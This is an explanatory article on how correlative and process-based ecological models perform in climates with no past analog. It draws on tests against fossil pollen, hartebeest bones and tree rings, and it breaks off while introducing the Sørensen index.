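# Process-based and correlative models under conditions with no past analog

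## No-analog conditions and the two kinds of model

No-analog conditions are combinations of conditions that do not occur in the data a model was built on. The term comes from the study of past vegetation. Pollen builds up in lake mud year after year, so cores from lake beds in eastern North America give a dated record of the plants that grew nearby. Layers from roughly 17,000 to 12,000 years ago, when the ice sheets were retreating, contain mixtures with no modern counterpart, such as spruce, now typical of cold northern forests, together with a good deal of ash, elm and hornbeam. In a 2007 review, the ecologists John Williams and Stephen Jackson linked these plant communities to climates that also have no modern counterpart, with unusually large temperature differences between summer and winter. In the climate simulations they examined, climates unlike any on Earth now appear by 2100, mainly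 in the tropics and subtropics, where no warmer place exists to serve as a guide.

Predicting which trees will grow in a climate with no past analog requires running a model outside the conditions that supplied its data. Ecologists are often wary of doing this, especially with models that link species to climate by correlation. Climate scientists, however, project warming for carbon dioxide concentrations that have never been measured in the open air, and governments use the results in planning. Machine-learning researchers face the same problem with neural networks, and call inputs unlike the training data "out-of-distribution". How far each of these models can be trusted depends on its structure and on how the new conditions differ from those that supplied its data.

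Conditions can be new because a single variable goes outside its range in the data, as when a place becomes hotter than any place in the data. They can also be new because the variables combine in a way the data never contained, even though each stays within its range. Strong seasonality can be new in this second way, since neither the summers nor the winters need be unusual on their own. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, set out to build a tool to detect both kinds of novelty, because most existing methods checked only the range of each variable separately.

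### Correlative and process-based models

A correlative model fits a statistical relation between inputs and outcomes without representing what produces it. In *A Modeling Framework to Estimate and Project Species Distributions*, Raes and Aguirre‐Gutiérrez (2018) give the example of *Vaccinium phillyreoides*, a Bornean plant of the blueberry genus. They used collection locations and maps of environmental conditions to fit the probability of finding the plant to local conditions. The fitted probability falls as soil pH rises. The model doesn't represent the plant's roots or how less acid soil affects them, and it doesn't need to in order to map the plant on Borneo today.

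A process-based model computes the outcome from equations for the processes that produce it. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) uses a very simple one, a mass on a spring with a damper (a device whose fluid resists motion). By Newton's second law, the mass times its acceleration equals the sum of the spring force, −*kx*, and the damper force, −*cv*, where *x* is the displacement and *v* is the velocity. A modeller who has seen only masses of 1 and 2 in motion must predict the highest speed that a mass of 5 will reach after release from a displacement of 4.

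A simple calculation shows the difference between the two kinds of model. Without the damper, and with *k* equal to 3, the highest speed is 4√(*k*/*m*), which is 6.9 for a mass of 1 and 4.9 for a mass of 2. A straight line through those two results drops by 2.0 for each unit of mass, so at a mass of 5 it gives a top speed of −1.2, which is impossible. Newton's law gives 3.1. A curve in which speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the mass would also give 3.1, but any number of curves pass through two points, and there is no reason in the data to prefer that one.

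Few working models are purely process-based or purely correlative. Even in the spring equation, −*kx* is only an empirical summary of how springs behave, and *k* has to come from data. Oliver and colleagues call this a composite model, in which less reliable formulas are embedded in highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of energy or Newton's law. Climate modellers call an embedded formula a parameterisation when it stands in for a process too small or too poorly known to compute directly.

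Species models mix the two kinds even more. In *Process, correlation and parameter fitting in species distribution models*, Schymanski, Dormann and colleagues (2013) responded to critics who wanted to keep process-based, correlative and "fitted process-based" models in separate classes. They preferred a continuum, because most process-based studies of species combine directly measured parameters with parameters adjusted until the output looked right. They also warned about models in the middle of that continuum. If the equations and the independent knowledge behind them don't constrain the outcome enough, fitting the remaining parameters to a map of where the species lives can produce a model that extrapolates as badly as a plain correlation but seems more authoritative than it should because of its equations.

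Adjusting a model's numbers so that its output matches data is called calibration, or tuning among climate modellers. A hindcast is a model run for a past period, which the modeller then checks against records of that period. Van der Meersch, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) did this for European trees in *Paleorecords Reveal Biological Mechanisms Crucial for Reliable Species Range Shift Projections*, using 12,000 years of fossil pollen.

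In climate science, radiative forcing is the change an outside factor causes in the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. Added carbon dioxide, for example, reduces the heat that escapes to space. Climate sensitivity is the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The full warming takes centuries because the oceans warm slowly.

### Measuring novelty

The simplest measure scores each variable separately. In an example from Raes and Aguirre‐Gutiérrez, present temperatures run from 10 to 20 °C and a place is due to reach 25 °C. That is 5 degrees beyond a range of 10, so the place scores (20 − 25)/(20 − 10) × 100 = −50. Values inside the present range score between 0 and 100. With several variables, the usual map shows the lowest score at each place. According to the manual page for an open-source mapping tool from OSGeo, the method of Mesgaran and colleagues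 instead adds the excesses together, so a place slightly out of range on many variables no longer looks nearly normal.

A range check cannot detect a new combination of familiar values. For that, Mesgaran and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data after allowing for the way the variables move together. Imagine a region where July averages 20 °C across the calibration sites, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and January averages 0 °C, with a standard deviation of 8. Places with warm summers mostly have mild winters there, and the correlation between the two months is 0.9. Two new sites both expect a July of 26 °C. One expects a January of 12 °C and the other a January of −12 °C. If the calibration sites run from 10 to 30 °C in July and from −20 to 20 °C in January, both new sites pass the range check easily. With two variables,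 the distance *D* follows from

*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation and each *z* is a value's distance from its average in standard deviations. All four temperatures lie 1.5 standard deviations from their averages. For the site with the mild winter, *D*² is 0.45/0.19, or 2.4, and *D* is about 1.5. For the site with the hard winter, *D*² is 8.55/0.19, or 45, and *D* is about 6.7. The second site is more than four times as far from the centre, although no single number about it is unusual. The scoring in the OSGeo tool sets the boundary of familiar combinations at 1 and counts anything above that as novel. (Measuring from the centre has a weakness of its own. If the data form a ring or two separate clumps, a point in the empty middle looks perfectly ordinary.)

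To compare the climate of a whole continent in two periods, Van der Meersch and colleagues represent each period as a cloud of points along three axes that summarise seasonal temperature and rainfall. They then estimate the volume each cloud fills and how much the two volumes overlap. Their climatic dissimilarity is 1 minus twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. For example, two climates that each fill 10 units and share 5 of them have a dissimilarity of 1 − 10/20, or 0.5. The measure ranges from 0 for identical climates to 1 for climates that don't overlap.

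Compared with the twentieth century, Europe's climate of about 12,000 years ago scores roughly 0.45 to 0.55, close to the projected score for the end of this century. Since 11,500 years ago the score has stayed between 0.08 and 0.29, a level the continent may reach again in the second quarter of this century. These figures help in choosing which past periods would make a hard test, but they don't show the direction of change. Europe 12,000 years ago was at the end of a cold spell, whereas the coming change is towards heat. The range check has the same limitation. In the example from Raes and Aguirre‐Gutiérrez, a future of 5 °C and a future of 25 °C both score −50.

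In *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change*, Chen, Liang and Feng tested whether high scores go with large errors, using simulated data for which they had written the true relation. They fitted a regression and a random forest (an average over many decision trees), then moved the input variables beyond their original range, changed the correlation between them, or did both. Prediction errors doubled when the inputs rose by 0.4 on the scale they used, and also when the correlation changed by more than 0.9.

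A changed correlation harms predictions because, while two variables rise and fall together, the data cannot show which of them matters. A model that relies on the wrong one predicts well only until the correlation changes. The regression held up better than the random forest, which returns the same value however far an input goes beyond the range of the data. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since the true relations in the experiment were of a form that suits a regression.

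Users of species models have to choose how the model behaves outside the range of conditions it was fitted to. Raes and Aguirre‐Gutiérrez list three options: set the probability of finding the species to zero, hold it at its value at the edge of that range, or extend the fitted curve. No observation supports any of these over the others.

### What a process-based model needs in order to extrapolate

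By any of these measures, a mass of 5 is far outside data on masses of 1 and 2, yet Newton's law still worked. Oliver and colleagues explain that this can happen because the conditions that matter to a formula embedded in a model usually differ from those that matter to the model as a whole. An engineer may design a building with a shape and load that nobody has tried before, but the formula for how its steel deforms depends only on local conditions such as strain and temperature, which may stay within the range that laboratory tests have covered. Similarly, the heavier mass never stretches the spring past 4, a stretch the lighter masses had already produced, and it moves the damper more slowly than they did.

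The theory does the extrapolating, then, and the embedded formulas should not have to. For a new set of conditions this leads to three questions, which apply as well to a model of a forest as to a model of the atmosphere or of a trained network:

1. Has anyone tested each part over the range which that part will meet?
2. Do the parts still give the right result in combination?
3. Does any process that the model leaves out begin to matter in the new conditions?

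Checking whether a model stays within its tested range means running it and comparing the conditions each part went through with the conditions in that part's tests. This is easy for a steel beam but harder when nobody is sure which variables a formula should depend on, and Oliver and colleagues concede that for some embedded models, finding the boundary of the tested range is itself a research problem. They also ask whether the tests were sensitive to what matters for the prediction. If a prediction depends on a number that none of the available data constrain, agreement with those data is no evidence for the prediction.

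Components that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. In one version of the spring exercise, the modeller notices that the damper warms with use, which presumably changes the viscosity of its fluid. A short bench test of the damper alone might never heat it enough to show this. In the full system the heat builds up, and a formula based only on speed leaves out temperature. Oliver and colleagues therefore want some tests on systems close to the one of interest, with measurements that would change noticeably if the doubtful component were wrong.

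Schymanski and colleagues describe a different way that combining models can fail. A modeller fits a map of suitable habitat to the places where a species lives now, then adds a sensible model of how fast the species spreads. But the species may be absent from some good places only because it never reached them. The fitted map already treats those places as poor, so the combined model counts slow spread twice.

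The question about missing processes is the hardest of the three to answer. Carbon dioxide, for example, has nearly the same concentration everywhere at any one moment, so a map of where trees grow today contains almost no information about how the gas affects them. A model fitted to that map has no term for it. At the start of the Holocene, the warm period that began about 12,000 years ago, the air held around 240 parts per million, well below the present level, and checking temperature and rainfall would not reveal the difference. A modeller who knows that plants respond to carbon dioxide can at least add that response to a model.

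Modellers cannot add a process to a model until someone has recognised it. Oliver and colleagues admit that their procedure would miss such a gap if the measurements available for testing were insensitive to it, and that it relies on outside knowledge of the system being correct. They think observing the system of interest itself gives the best chance of noticing an unsuspected process. No such experiment is available in advance for a continent or a planet, and the nearest substitute is a hindcast of a period when conditions were very different. A hindcast can expose a missing process only if that process was also at work in the period tested.

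## How correlative species models work and where they fail

Most forecasts of where plants and animals will live in a warmer climate come from species distribution models, also called climate envelope models or ecological niche models. These correlative models compare the climate where a species occurs with the climate elsewhere, and use the comparison to map suitable places. The steps hardly vary from one species to the next. *Evaluating species distribution model predictions through time against paleozoological records* (Lazagabaster, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) follows all of them for the hartebeest, a large African antelope, and then compares the results with animal bones spanning nearly 8,000 years.

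### From sightings to a map of the future

A correlative model is built from a list of places where people have seen the species. The hartebeest team downloaded 1,661 sightings from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post photographs for others to identify, and 812 records from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a public database. These records cluster in national parks and around research sites, so a model fitted to all of them would partly describe where people go. The team divided the map into the cells of its climate grid, each about 200 kilometres across, and kept at most one record per cell, which left 106.

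A model also needs places without the species for comparison, but few people record those. The usual substitute is a random sample of places with no sighting, called pseudo-absences, though some of these may be good habitat that nobody has searched. The climate data come in layers, which are grids that give one variable, such as the mean temperature of the coldest month, for every cell. The team began with variables for temperature, rainfall, moisture and terrain, dropped those that largely duplicated others, and kept five: annual rainfall, the temperatures of the coldest and warmest months, elevation, and the roughness of the terrain.

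The next step is to fit a response curve. Logistic regression with a single variable uses the equation

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*

where *p* is the probability of finding the species and *T* is temperature. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, so *p* stays between 0 and 1 however hot or cold it gets. A computer searches for the *a* and *b* that make the recorded presences and absences most probable. If *a* is −6 and *b* is 0.5, then *p* is 0.50 at 12 °C and 0.88 at 16 °C, and each extra degree multiplies the odds by 1.65. Many species do best at intermediate temperatures, so modellers often add a term *cT*². When *c* is negative, the curve becomes a hump with its peak at −*b*/(2*c*). The hartebeest team allowed squared terms in its regressions and nothing of higher order, because more complicated shapes seldom make biological sense.

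MaxEnt, short for maximum entropy, is one of the most widely used alternatives. It needs only presence records and a description of the climate across the whole study area. For example, a map might have three cells, at 10, 12 and 14 °C, and the records might have an average temperature of 13 °C. Many ways of spreading the species over the three cells give that average, and MaxEnt picks the most even one. This puts 11.6, 26.8 and 61.6 per cent of the species in the three cells. Each cell gets 2.3 times the weight of the cell 2 degrees cooler, because the most even solution always has an exponential form. Real applications match many such averages at once, including those of squares and products of the variables. If the climate warmed, the formula from the three-cell example would give a cell at 20 °C 12 times the weight of the cell at 14 °C, although no record came from anywhere that warm.

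Once the response is fitted, the modeller can compute a score for every cell and choose a cut-off that separates suitable from unsuitable cells. To project the map into the future, the modeller replaces today's climate layers with those a climate model has simulated for, say, 2080, and keeps the fitted coefficients unchanged. The hartebeest team did the same for eight past periods.

The most common check on the present-day map is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen place with the species above a randomly chosen place without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The hartebeest models fitted to the sightings averaged 0.88.

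### The niche that the records show

Keeping the coefficients fixed makes sense only if they describe what the species can tolerate. In 1957 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson distinguished the fundamental niche, all the conditions under which a population could sustain itself, from the realised niche, the conditions the species actually occupies. Records can show only the realised niche. *No-analog climates and shifting realized niches during the late quaternary* (Veloz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) lists three reasons why the realised niche may be smaller. Other species may keep the species out of suitable places, it may never have reached them, or the suitable climate may not currently exist anywhere. A regression treats absence for any of these reasons as intolerance of the conditions.

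Hunting can also remove a species from places where the climate suits it. The hartebeest now lives only south of the Sahara, but one subspecies survived in Mediterranean areas from Morocco to Egypt until hunters wiped it out early in the twentieth century. Lazagabaster and colleagues fitted models to sightings, to an expert map of the present range, and to a map of the range the animal would probably have if people had never interfered. Only the models fitted to that reconstructed range marked parts of northern Africa as suitable today. Without knowing the species' history, a modeller would have attributed its absence from the north to climate.

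Competitors and barriers also shape the mapped range, usually in ways that modellers can't correct for. Introduced species give some idea of the resulting error, because they leave behind the species they lived with. *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space* (Charney, Record and colleagues, 2021) recounts a study of five South African dung beetles introduced to Australia. The native ranges predicted the new ranges well for two of the beetles and badly for the other three. Veloz and colleagues suggest that enemies and competitors often set a species' limits at home, while the physical environment sets them abroad. Introduced species may also evolve in their new range, which makes such cases hard to interpret.

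### Past the edge of the data

When some of the climate that suits a species exists nowhere today, the data stop before the species reaches its limit, and ecologists call the resulting response curve truncated. Suppose that all the sites surveyed for a tree, whether or not it grows there, have mean temperatures between 8 and 18 °C because the region contains nothing warmer. The tree's response could be the logistic curve given above, which only rises. It could also be that curve multiplied by 1/(1 + *e*^(2(*T* − 20))), a factor that stays close to 1 until the temperature nears 20 °C and then drops almost to 0, as it would if the tree could not tolerate more heat.

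| Mean temperature | Rising curve | Curve with a heat limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 °C | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 12 °C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 °C | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 18 °C (edge of the data) | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 20 °C | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 22 °C | 0.99 | 0.02 |

At 18 °C, the rising curve predicts the tree in about 95 of 100 plots, and the curve with a heat limit predicts it in about 94. Chance alone shifts such a count by about 2, so telling the curves apart would take many hundreds of plots at that temperature. Four degrees past the edge, the rising curve predicts that the tree is almost certainly present, while the curve with a heat limit predicts that it is almost certainly absent.

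The data don't show how this tree responds at 22 °C, so the prediction depends on how the software extrapolates. Of the three options Raes and Aguirre‐Gutiérrez describe, setting everything outside the data to zero would give a probability of 0, holding the value at the edge of the data (which modellers call clamping) would give 0.95, and extending the rising curve would give 0.99. Clamping is less cautious than it sounds, because it predicts a high probability when the curve is still high where the data end.

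Qiao, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *An evaluation of transferability of ecological niche models*, compared 11 algorithms on 16 virtual species, whose true niches they knew because they had defined them. They placed the species in the real climates of Eurasia, divided each species' potential range into six regions, fitted every algorithm to one region and predicted the other five. The simplest envelope method, which draws a box around the recorded conditions, cut the response off at the edge of those conditions. Boosted regression trees, which add up many small decision trees, clamped the response, meaning they held it constant beyond the edge. Logistic regression extended its curve past the edge, and MaxEnt extended its own for some distance and then clamped.

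Qiao and colleagues scored the maps by the true skill statistic, which is the share of occupied places a model gets right plus the share of empty places it gets right, minus 1. A score of 0 means no skill. All 11 algorithms did well in climates that overlapped with those of the calibration region and got worse as climates became less like those in that region. Algorithms that cut the response off near the edge of the calibration range scored almost zero outside it, because they missed most of the places where the species could live. MaxEnt found the most occupied places there but also wrongly included the most empty ones. No algorithm recovered the true niche from one region. Logistic regression came closest, but Qiao and colleagues warn against reading much into that, since one set of records is compatible with infinitely many fundamental niches. The ranking also depended on the calibration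 data, with MaxEnt among the best when the data covered one region and among the worst when they covered five.

Modellers can at least mark where such guesses begin. The range scores described earlier, which turn negative outside the data, come from the multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS), which Elith and colleagues published in 2010. Inside the range, a variable's score is twice the percentage of data points on whichever side of its value has fewer, so a median value scores 100 and an extreme value scores close to 0. The map shows each place's lowest score across all the variables. The tree's future site at 22 °C scores (18 − 22)/(18 − 8) × 100 = −40, and a modeller would shade it as extrapolation. The score is −40 whichever curve is true, so the shading is a warning about the forecast but doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

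### Climate variables that come apart

Like any range check, a similarity surface misses new combinations of familiar values, and a model can be badly wrong under those combinations. Suppose the temperatures of 8 to 18 °C in the tree example are July averages, and January is always exactly 20 °C colder than July across the region. Then the log-odds −6 + 0.5 × July and 4 + 0.5 × January are equal at every site, and a model fitted to either variable produces the same map. Now suppose one site's July average becomes 16 °C and its January average −10 °C, both well inside their present ranges. The July model gives the tree a probability of 0.88 there, while the January model gives 0.27.

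The highly seasonal late-glacial climates of North America were new in this way, and in the simulations Veloz and colleagues used, they were most novel around 14,000 years ago.

The standard precaution is to discard strongly correlated variables. Charney and colleagues ran their models with 19 climate variables and again with nine that were only weakly correlated. The results were much the same for every algorithm except logistic regression, which predicted worse with the shorter list. This is not very surprising, because dropping January from the tree's model would leave only a July curve, which is wrong if the tree responds to winter cold. Chen and colleagues also showed in simulations that the harm comes from the correlation changing afterwards, which no treatment of the original data can prevent.

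### Tests in other places and other times

Charney and colleagues tested how much these problems matter for real species, using 286,551 forest inventory plots in the western United States. For each of 108 tree species, they divided the map into quarters at the median latitude and longitude of the species' records. They fitted 11 algorithms (one of them an average of the others) to each quarter and predicted the opposite one, for up to 432 predictions per algorithm.

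Every algorithm averaged an AUC above 0.7 within the quarter that supplied the data, but many predictions for the opposite quarter were worse than chance. Logistic regression beat chance in 79 per cent of cases, MaxEnt in 68 per cent, neural networks in 64 per cent and the box method in 46 per cent. The typical error was gross over-prediction, with narrow-range trees forecast for most of the plots. Accuracy fell on both measures as the climate grew less like that of the calibration quarter, while distance in kilometres mattered on only one. Charney and colleagues conclude that a manager choosing reserves for a single species might do better with a paper map and some knowledge of natural history.

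This test is harder than most forecasts because a forecaster would use the whole range, while these models were fitted to only a quarter of it, with default software settings and no soil data. Even so, the median AUC in the unfamiliar quarter was near 0.7 for most algorithms, so the models were informative on average. That average doesn't show how well a model would work for a single endangered tree species.

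Fossil pollen can be used to test these models across time. Veloz and colleagues fitted models for 20 kinds of plant in eastern North America, mostly genera, using pollen from 21,000 to 15,000 years ago and simulated climates for the same period. They then used the models to predict modern pollen. For comparison, they ran the usual check on a distribution model, holding back a tenth of the old data at a time and predicting it from the rest. For oak, the correlation between predicted and observed pollen was 0.79 on the held-back data and 0.47 for the modern map, which still had roughly the right shape. For ash, the correlation fell from 0.64 to −0.17. The model predicted almost no ash in the modern landscape, although moderate amounts of its pollen fall in the upper Midwest.

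Across the 20 plants, the score on held-back data accounted for only about a third of the variation in how well the models did in the modern climate. Averaging several algorithms didn't help. The models did better for plants that had kept to the same climates. Ash, elm and hornbeam were abundant in the highly seasonal late-glacial climates but had moved to quite different ones.

Veloz and colleagues think it more likely that those trees had always been able to live in both climates than that they evolved. The overlap between past and present niches grew as the climate warmed after 15,000 years ago, shrank when the cold returned, and grew again afterwards. Evolution would have had to reverse itself twice within a few thousand years to produce this pattern. Errors in the simulated climates could explain part of the shift, although a second climate model gave much the same result. One species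 of ash may also have replaced another unnoticed, because pollen often identifies only the genus. Black ash, the most likely late-glacial species, is still widespread today, which is some evidence against a replacement.

If neighbours shape a species' range, modelling many species together might help. *Controlled comparison of species- and community-level models across novel climates and communities* (Maguire, Nieto-Lugilde and colleagues, 2016) compared five methods that model each species separately with five counterparts that fit whole communities at once, using 21,000 years of pollen data from the same part of the continent. Both kinds performed poorly when projected to distant periods. Data on which species occur together describe the communities of the calibration period, and those communities also broke up.

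The hartebeest models did worse still. Lazagabaster and colleagues used nine modelling methods, three sources of records and ten sets of pseudo-absences to make 2,160 maps of the hartebeest's distribution across eight past periods. The average AUC was between 0.88 and 0.96 against the present-day distribution, depending on the source of records, but between 0.58 and 0.61 against the bones. The methods that fitted the present best often did not fit the past best, so a model's present-day score is a poor basis for choosing it to make predictions for a changed climate.

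Poor fossil preservation may explain part of the collapse in performance. Hartebeest may have lived at a site without leaving remains, and a correct prediction of their presence would then count as an error. The team checked this by removing the sites with the fewest species, where a lack of hartebeest remains is the weakest evidence that the animal was absent. If poor preservation were the main problem, the scores should have risen. Instead, the measures that count both presences and absences fell further, though the ranking of the three sources of records stayed the same.

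### Where the models do well

Correlative models are useful partly because they need relatively little data and can be fitted in large numbers. The hartebeest model used 106 points, and Charney and colleagues fitted nearly 5,000 models for one paper. Models built on physiology or population growth need measurements that, for most species, nobody has made across the whole range, so there are few alternatives to correlative models for forecasting thousands of species this decade.

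Models also score better in these tests when the climate has changed less. Veloz and colleagues fitted models to each past millennium in turn and used each one to predict the present. Accuracy improved as the calibration period moved closer to the present, until 7,000 years ago, after which the choice of millennium made no difference. Comparisons within the twentieth century, which Veloz and colleagues review, found moderate accuracy for birds, plants and insects. Sang and Hamann (2019) used 51,427 pollen records from 1,384 North American locations and found that distribution models accurately hindcast most past plant communities. The models failed on communities with no modern equivalent, including a birch parkland that also had a distinct climate.

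How much protection this offers depends on how much the climate changes. Roberts and Hamann (2012) attributed a failure of their hindcasts partly to no-analog climates, but concluded that such climates should not spoil forecasts for the next century because the projected differences were only about as large as those of the middle Holocene. The European figures of Van der Meersch and colleagues support this conclusion for the next few decades but not for the end of the century, when the projected dissimilarity approaches that of 12,000 years ago. The two studies cover different continents, and each may be right for the continent it covers.

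### Warm places and warm years

All of these models assume that differences between places can predict changes over time, whether or not the conditions are novel. If a species thrives in places 2 degrees warmer than a given site, the model predicts that 2 degrees of warming at that site will benefit the species.

Perret, Evans and Sax (2023), in *A species' response to spatial climatic variation does not predict its response*, tested this directly with ponderosa pine, a conifer of western North America. They took cores from 339 trees at 23 sites across most of the species' range and measured the annual rings. Since temperatures in the region were fairly stable until the early 1980s and then rose, they could fit a model to the rings from 1900 to 1982 and check it against those from 1982 to 2015. Leaving out rainfall and tree size, the model has the form

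ln *G* = *a* + *b* × *C* + *c* × (*T* − *C*)

where *G* is the wood a tree adds in a year, *C* is the long-run average temperature of its site and *T* is the temperature of that year. The coefficient *b* compares warm sites with cool sites, and *c* compares warm years with cool years at the same site.

*b* and *c* had opposite signs. Trees at warmer sites grew faster (*b*), but trees everywhere grew more slowly in warmer years (*c*). Forecasts from *b* therefore showed growth rising after 1982, but it fell, as forecasts from *c* showed. At sites that had warmed by more than about 0.5 °C, the predictions from *b* were negatively correlated with the growth that followed, while those from *c* matched it well. The gap widens in projections to 2100. Under a high-emissions scenario, *b* gives increases of up to 300 per cent, while *c* gives declines at most sites.

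With half a degree of warming, most of these sites were moving towards temperatures that ponderosa pine already occupied elsewhere, so a similarity surface would not have flagged this warming as novel. Perret and colleagues offer two explanations for why the trees can do well at warm sites but poorly in warm years. Each population may have adapted to its own climate, so warming moves even trees at cool sites away from the conditions that suit them. Warm sites may also differ from cool ones in soil, competition or land use. Either way, *b* mixes the effect of temperature with the effects of everything else that differs between sites.

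Perret and colleagues point out that they tested an assumption behind distribution models, not the models themselves, because growth doesn't always track presence. Evans, Dey and colleagues (2024), in *Tree rings reveal the transient risk of extinction*, came closer to testing the models with piñon pine, another conifer of the dry American West. They used 1,558 tree-ring series from 977 locations and inventory plots that record where the species is present and absent. The pine's probability of occurrence rises and then falls with temperature, as a distribution model would predict, so warming should help trees on the cold side of the peak. But the rings show less growth in warmer years almost everywhere. For about half of the range, the two kinds of evidence disagree on whether warming helps or harms the trees. Rings still don't measure deaths or seedlings, and slower growth doesn't necessarily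 mean that a population will disappear.

The tree-ring and pollen results can both be correct because they cover different lengths of time. Pollen from successive millennia reflects forests that had centuries to disperse, compete and adapt, and a map of suitable climate may describe reasonably well where a species eventually ends up. Evans and colleagues argue that the danger comes before then, when individuals have to live through a climate to which their population has not adapted. Ponderosa pines live for between 100 and 1,000 years, so many of the trees that will stand in 2080 are already growing at sites where their ancestors adapted to a cooler climate.

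## Process-based species models and how they compare in tests

A process-based species model uses equations for processes such as frost damage and water loss to compute how a plant or animal would fare in the weather at a given place. A modeller can run it for a climate that exists nowhere today, because the equations describe how the organism responds to weather rather than where it lives. Ecologists have long expected such models to extrapolate better than correlative ones. Van der Meersch and colleagues point out that most ecologists took this for granted, and they tested it with two established tree models, PHENOFIT and CASTANEA.

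### Two models of a tree

PHENOFIT simulates an average adult tree day by day. It uses daily weather and soil characteristics to calculate the tree's phenology, the dates when it unfolds its leaves, flowers, ripens its fruit and loses its leaves. It then computes the damage from frost and drought, which depends heavily on these dates, since a night at −4 °C may kill an open flower but leave a closed bud unharmed. The output is the tree's fitness, which combines its chance of surviving with its success in producing seed. The model has about 30 parameters.

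A much simplified rule for leaf dates shows why the order of events within a spring matters. Suppose the leaves open once the daily excess over 5 °C, added up from 1 March, reaches 150 degrees. If every day averages 10 °C, each adds 5 degrees and the leaves open around 30 March. If every day averages 12.5 °C, each adds 7.5 degrees and they open around 20 March. Now suppose the warming moves the last hard frost only from 25 March to 22 March. The frost then comes after the leaves open instead of before, so 2.5 °C of warming has increased the frost damage. A curve fitted to average temperature has no term for this order of events. Many real trees also need a spell of winter cold before their buds respond to warmth, so a very mild winter can delay the leaves.

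CASTANEA has about 80 parameters and tracks carbon and water. Leaves take in carbon dioxide and lose water through pores called stomata. The model uses daily weather and soil data to compute photosynthesis, how far the stomata open, how much water the tree gives off, and how much carbon it burns to maintain its tissues and grow new ones. The carbon left over is the tree's net primary production. In a dry summer, the soil water runs down and the stomata close, which reduces photosynthesis while the tree keeps burning carbon to stay alive. After enough such summers, the tree has no carbon left for growth.

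To turn fitness or production into a map of where a species lives, Van der Meersch and colleagues count a place as suitable if the value there exceeds a threshold. They chose the threshold that best reproduced the species' distribution in 1970–2000, so even a model whose parameters were all measured used that distribution at this last step.

### The heat balance of an animal

Models of animals often start from heat, an approach that Michael Kearney and Warren Porter laid out in 2009. An animal at a steady temperature loses heat as fast as it gains it, and physics supplies the terms. In simplified form,

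*T*body = *T*air + (*S* + *M* − *E*) / *h*

where *S* is the sunlight the animal absorbs, *M* the heat from its metabolism and *E* the heat that evaporation removes, all in watts per square metre of skin. The coefficient *h* is the heat each square metre gives up for every degree by which the body is warmer than the air. Take a lizard with *S* at 200, *M* at 5, *E* at 45 and *h* at 20, on a day when the air is at 35 °C. In the open its body reaches 43 °C. In the shade *S* drops to about zero and its body settles at 33 °C. If the species dies at 42 °C, it can live through such a day only where there is shade. Repeating the calculation for every hour of a year shows how long the animal can be out feeding.

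Heat moves between a lizard and the air in the same way at 35 °C as at 25 °C, even if no lizard of that species has lived through a 35 °C day. In *Forecasting species range dynamics with process-explicit models*, Briscoe, Elith and colleagues worry less about extrapolation when a model rests on physics of this kind, or on response curves that experimenters have measured up to the limits of survival. The physics doesn't supply the animal's temperature limits or habits, though. A heat-balance model of the cane toad, which is from the Americas and now spreading through Australia, needed the toad's body proportions, lethal temperatures, posture and choice of shelter, the temperatures of its breeding ponds, and how fast its eggs and tadpoles develop at different temperatures.

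### Why experiments can go beyond today's range

Some parameters in these models come from direct measurement, such as the temperature at which cold kills a leaf. Modellers estimate others by fitting one process to observations of that process, for example by adjusting the rule for leaf dates until it matches recorded dates. Neither method requires a map of where the species occurs.

Experimenters can also create conditions not found in the species' range. Growing seedlings in a chamber at 22 °C could show whether their response keeps rising with temperature or collapses near 20 °C, which a survey of sites between 8 and 18 °C could not show. In a chamber, an experimenter can change the winter temperature and leave the summer alone, which separates the effects of January and July temperatures. Those effects are impossible to separate on a map because the two temperatures vary together. Outdoors,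 researchers have raised carbon dioxide around standing forest and kept rain off plots of woodland.

A second reason to expect the parts of such a model to hold up is that photosynthesis depends on the light, warmth and moisture of the day, and a climate with no analog as a whole is still made up largely of days that occur somewhere now. Oliver and colleagues made the same argument about steel, whose formula depends on local strain and not on the shape of the building. The argument works less well for damage that accumulates, because four dry summers in a row may exhaust a tree in a way that a one-summer experiment would not reveal.

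### The hindcast of European forests

Until recently, there was little evidence to support this expectation. In *The predictive performance of process-explicit range change models remains largely untested* (2023), Uribe-Rivera, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues sorted the models into 29 types. For nine of these, they found studies that had compared the models with simpler ones on data from a different time. The comparisons dealt with dispersal, demography and imperfect detection (surveyors missing a species that is there). None isolated the effect of including physiology, evolution or interactions between species. Nobody had measured whether process-based models keep more of their skill than simpler ones when applied to another period.

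Van der Meersch and colleagues compared correlative and process-based models for beech, silver fir, holm oak (an evergreen) and two deciduous oaks. The five correlative algorithms were a penalised logistic regression, a generalised additive model (a more flexible regression), boosted regression trees, a random forest and MaxEnt. Their inputs were two soil properties and four climate variables that matter to trees (the temperature of the coldest month, annual rainfall, warmth from April to September, and the water balance in early summer). The process-based models were PHENOFIT and CASTANEA.

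The past climate data came from a simulation with the climate model HadCM3B. PHENOFIT and CASTANEA need daily weather, so the team used a weather generator to produce plausible daily sequences from monthly values. They ran every model for 30-year periods at 250-year intervals, back to 12,000 years ago.

Trees cannot occupy a newly suitable place until their seeds arrive, so the team added a simulation of migration. The simulation divided Europe into squares 500 metres across and let each species spread once a year, mostly over short distances but with a 1 per cent chance of a long jump. Each species started in the places its model classed as suitable 12,000 years ago, or 11,750 years ago if there were none at the earlier date. The migration rules were the same for all the models.

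The check was fossil pollen. The team counted beech or fir as present in a map cell when it supplied at least 1 per cent of the pollen there, and oak when it supplied 2.5 per cent. They then scored each map with the Sørensen index,

2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

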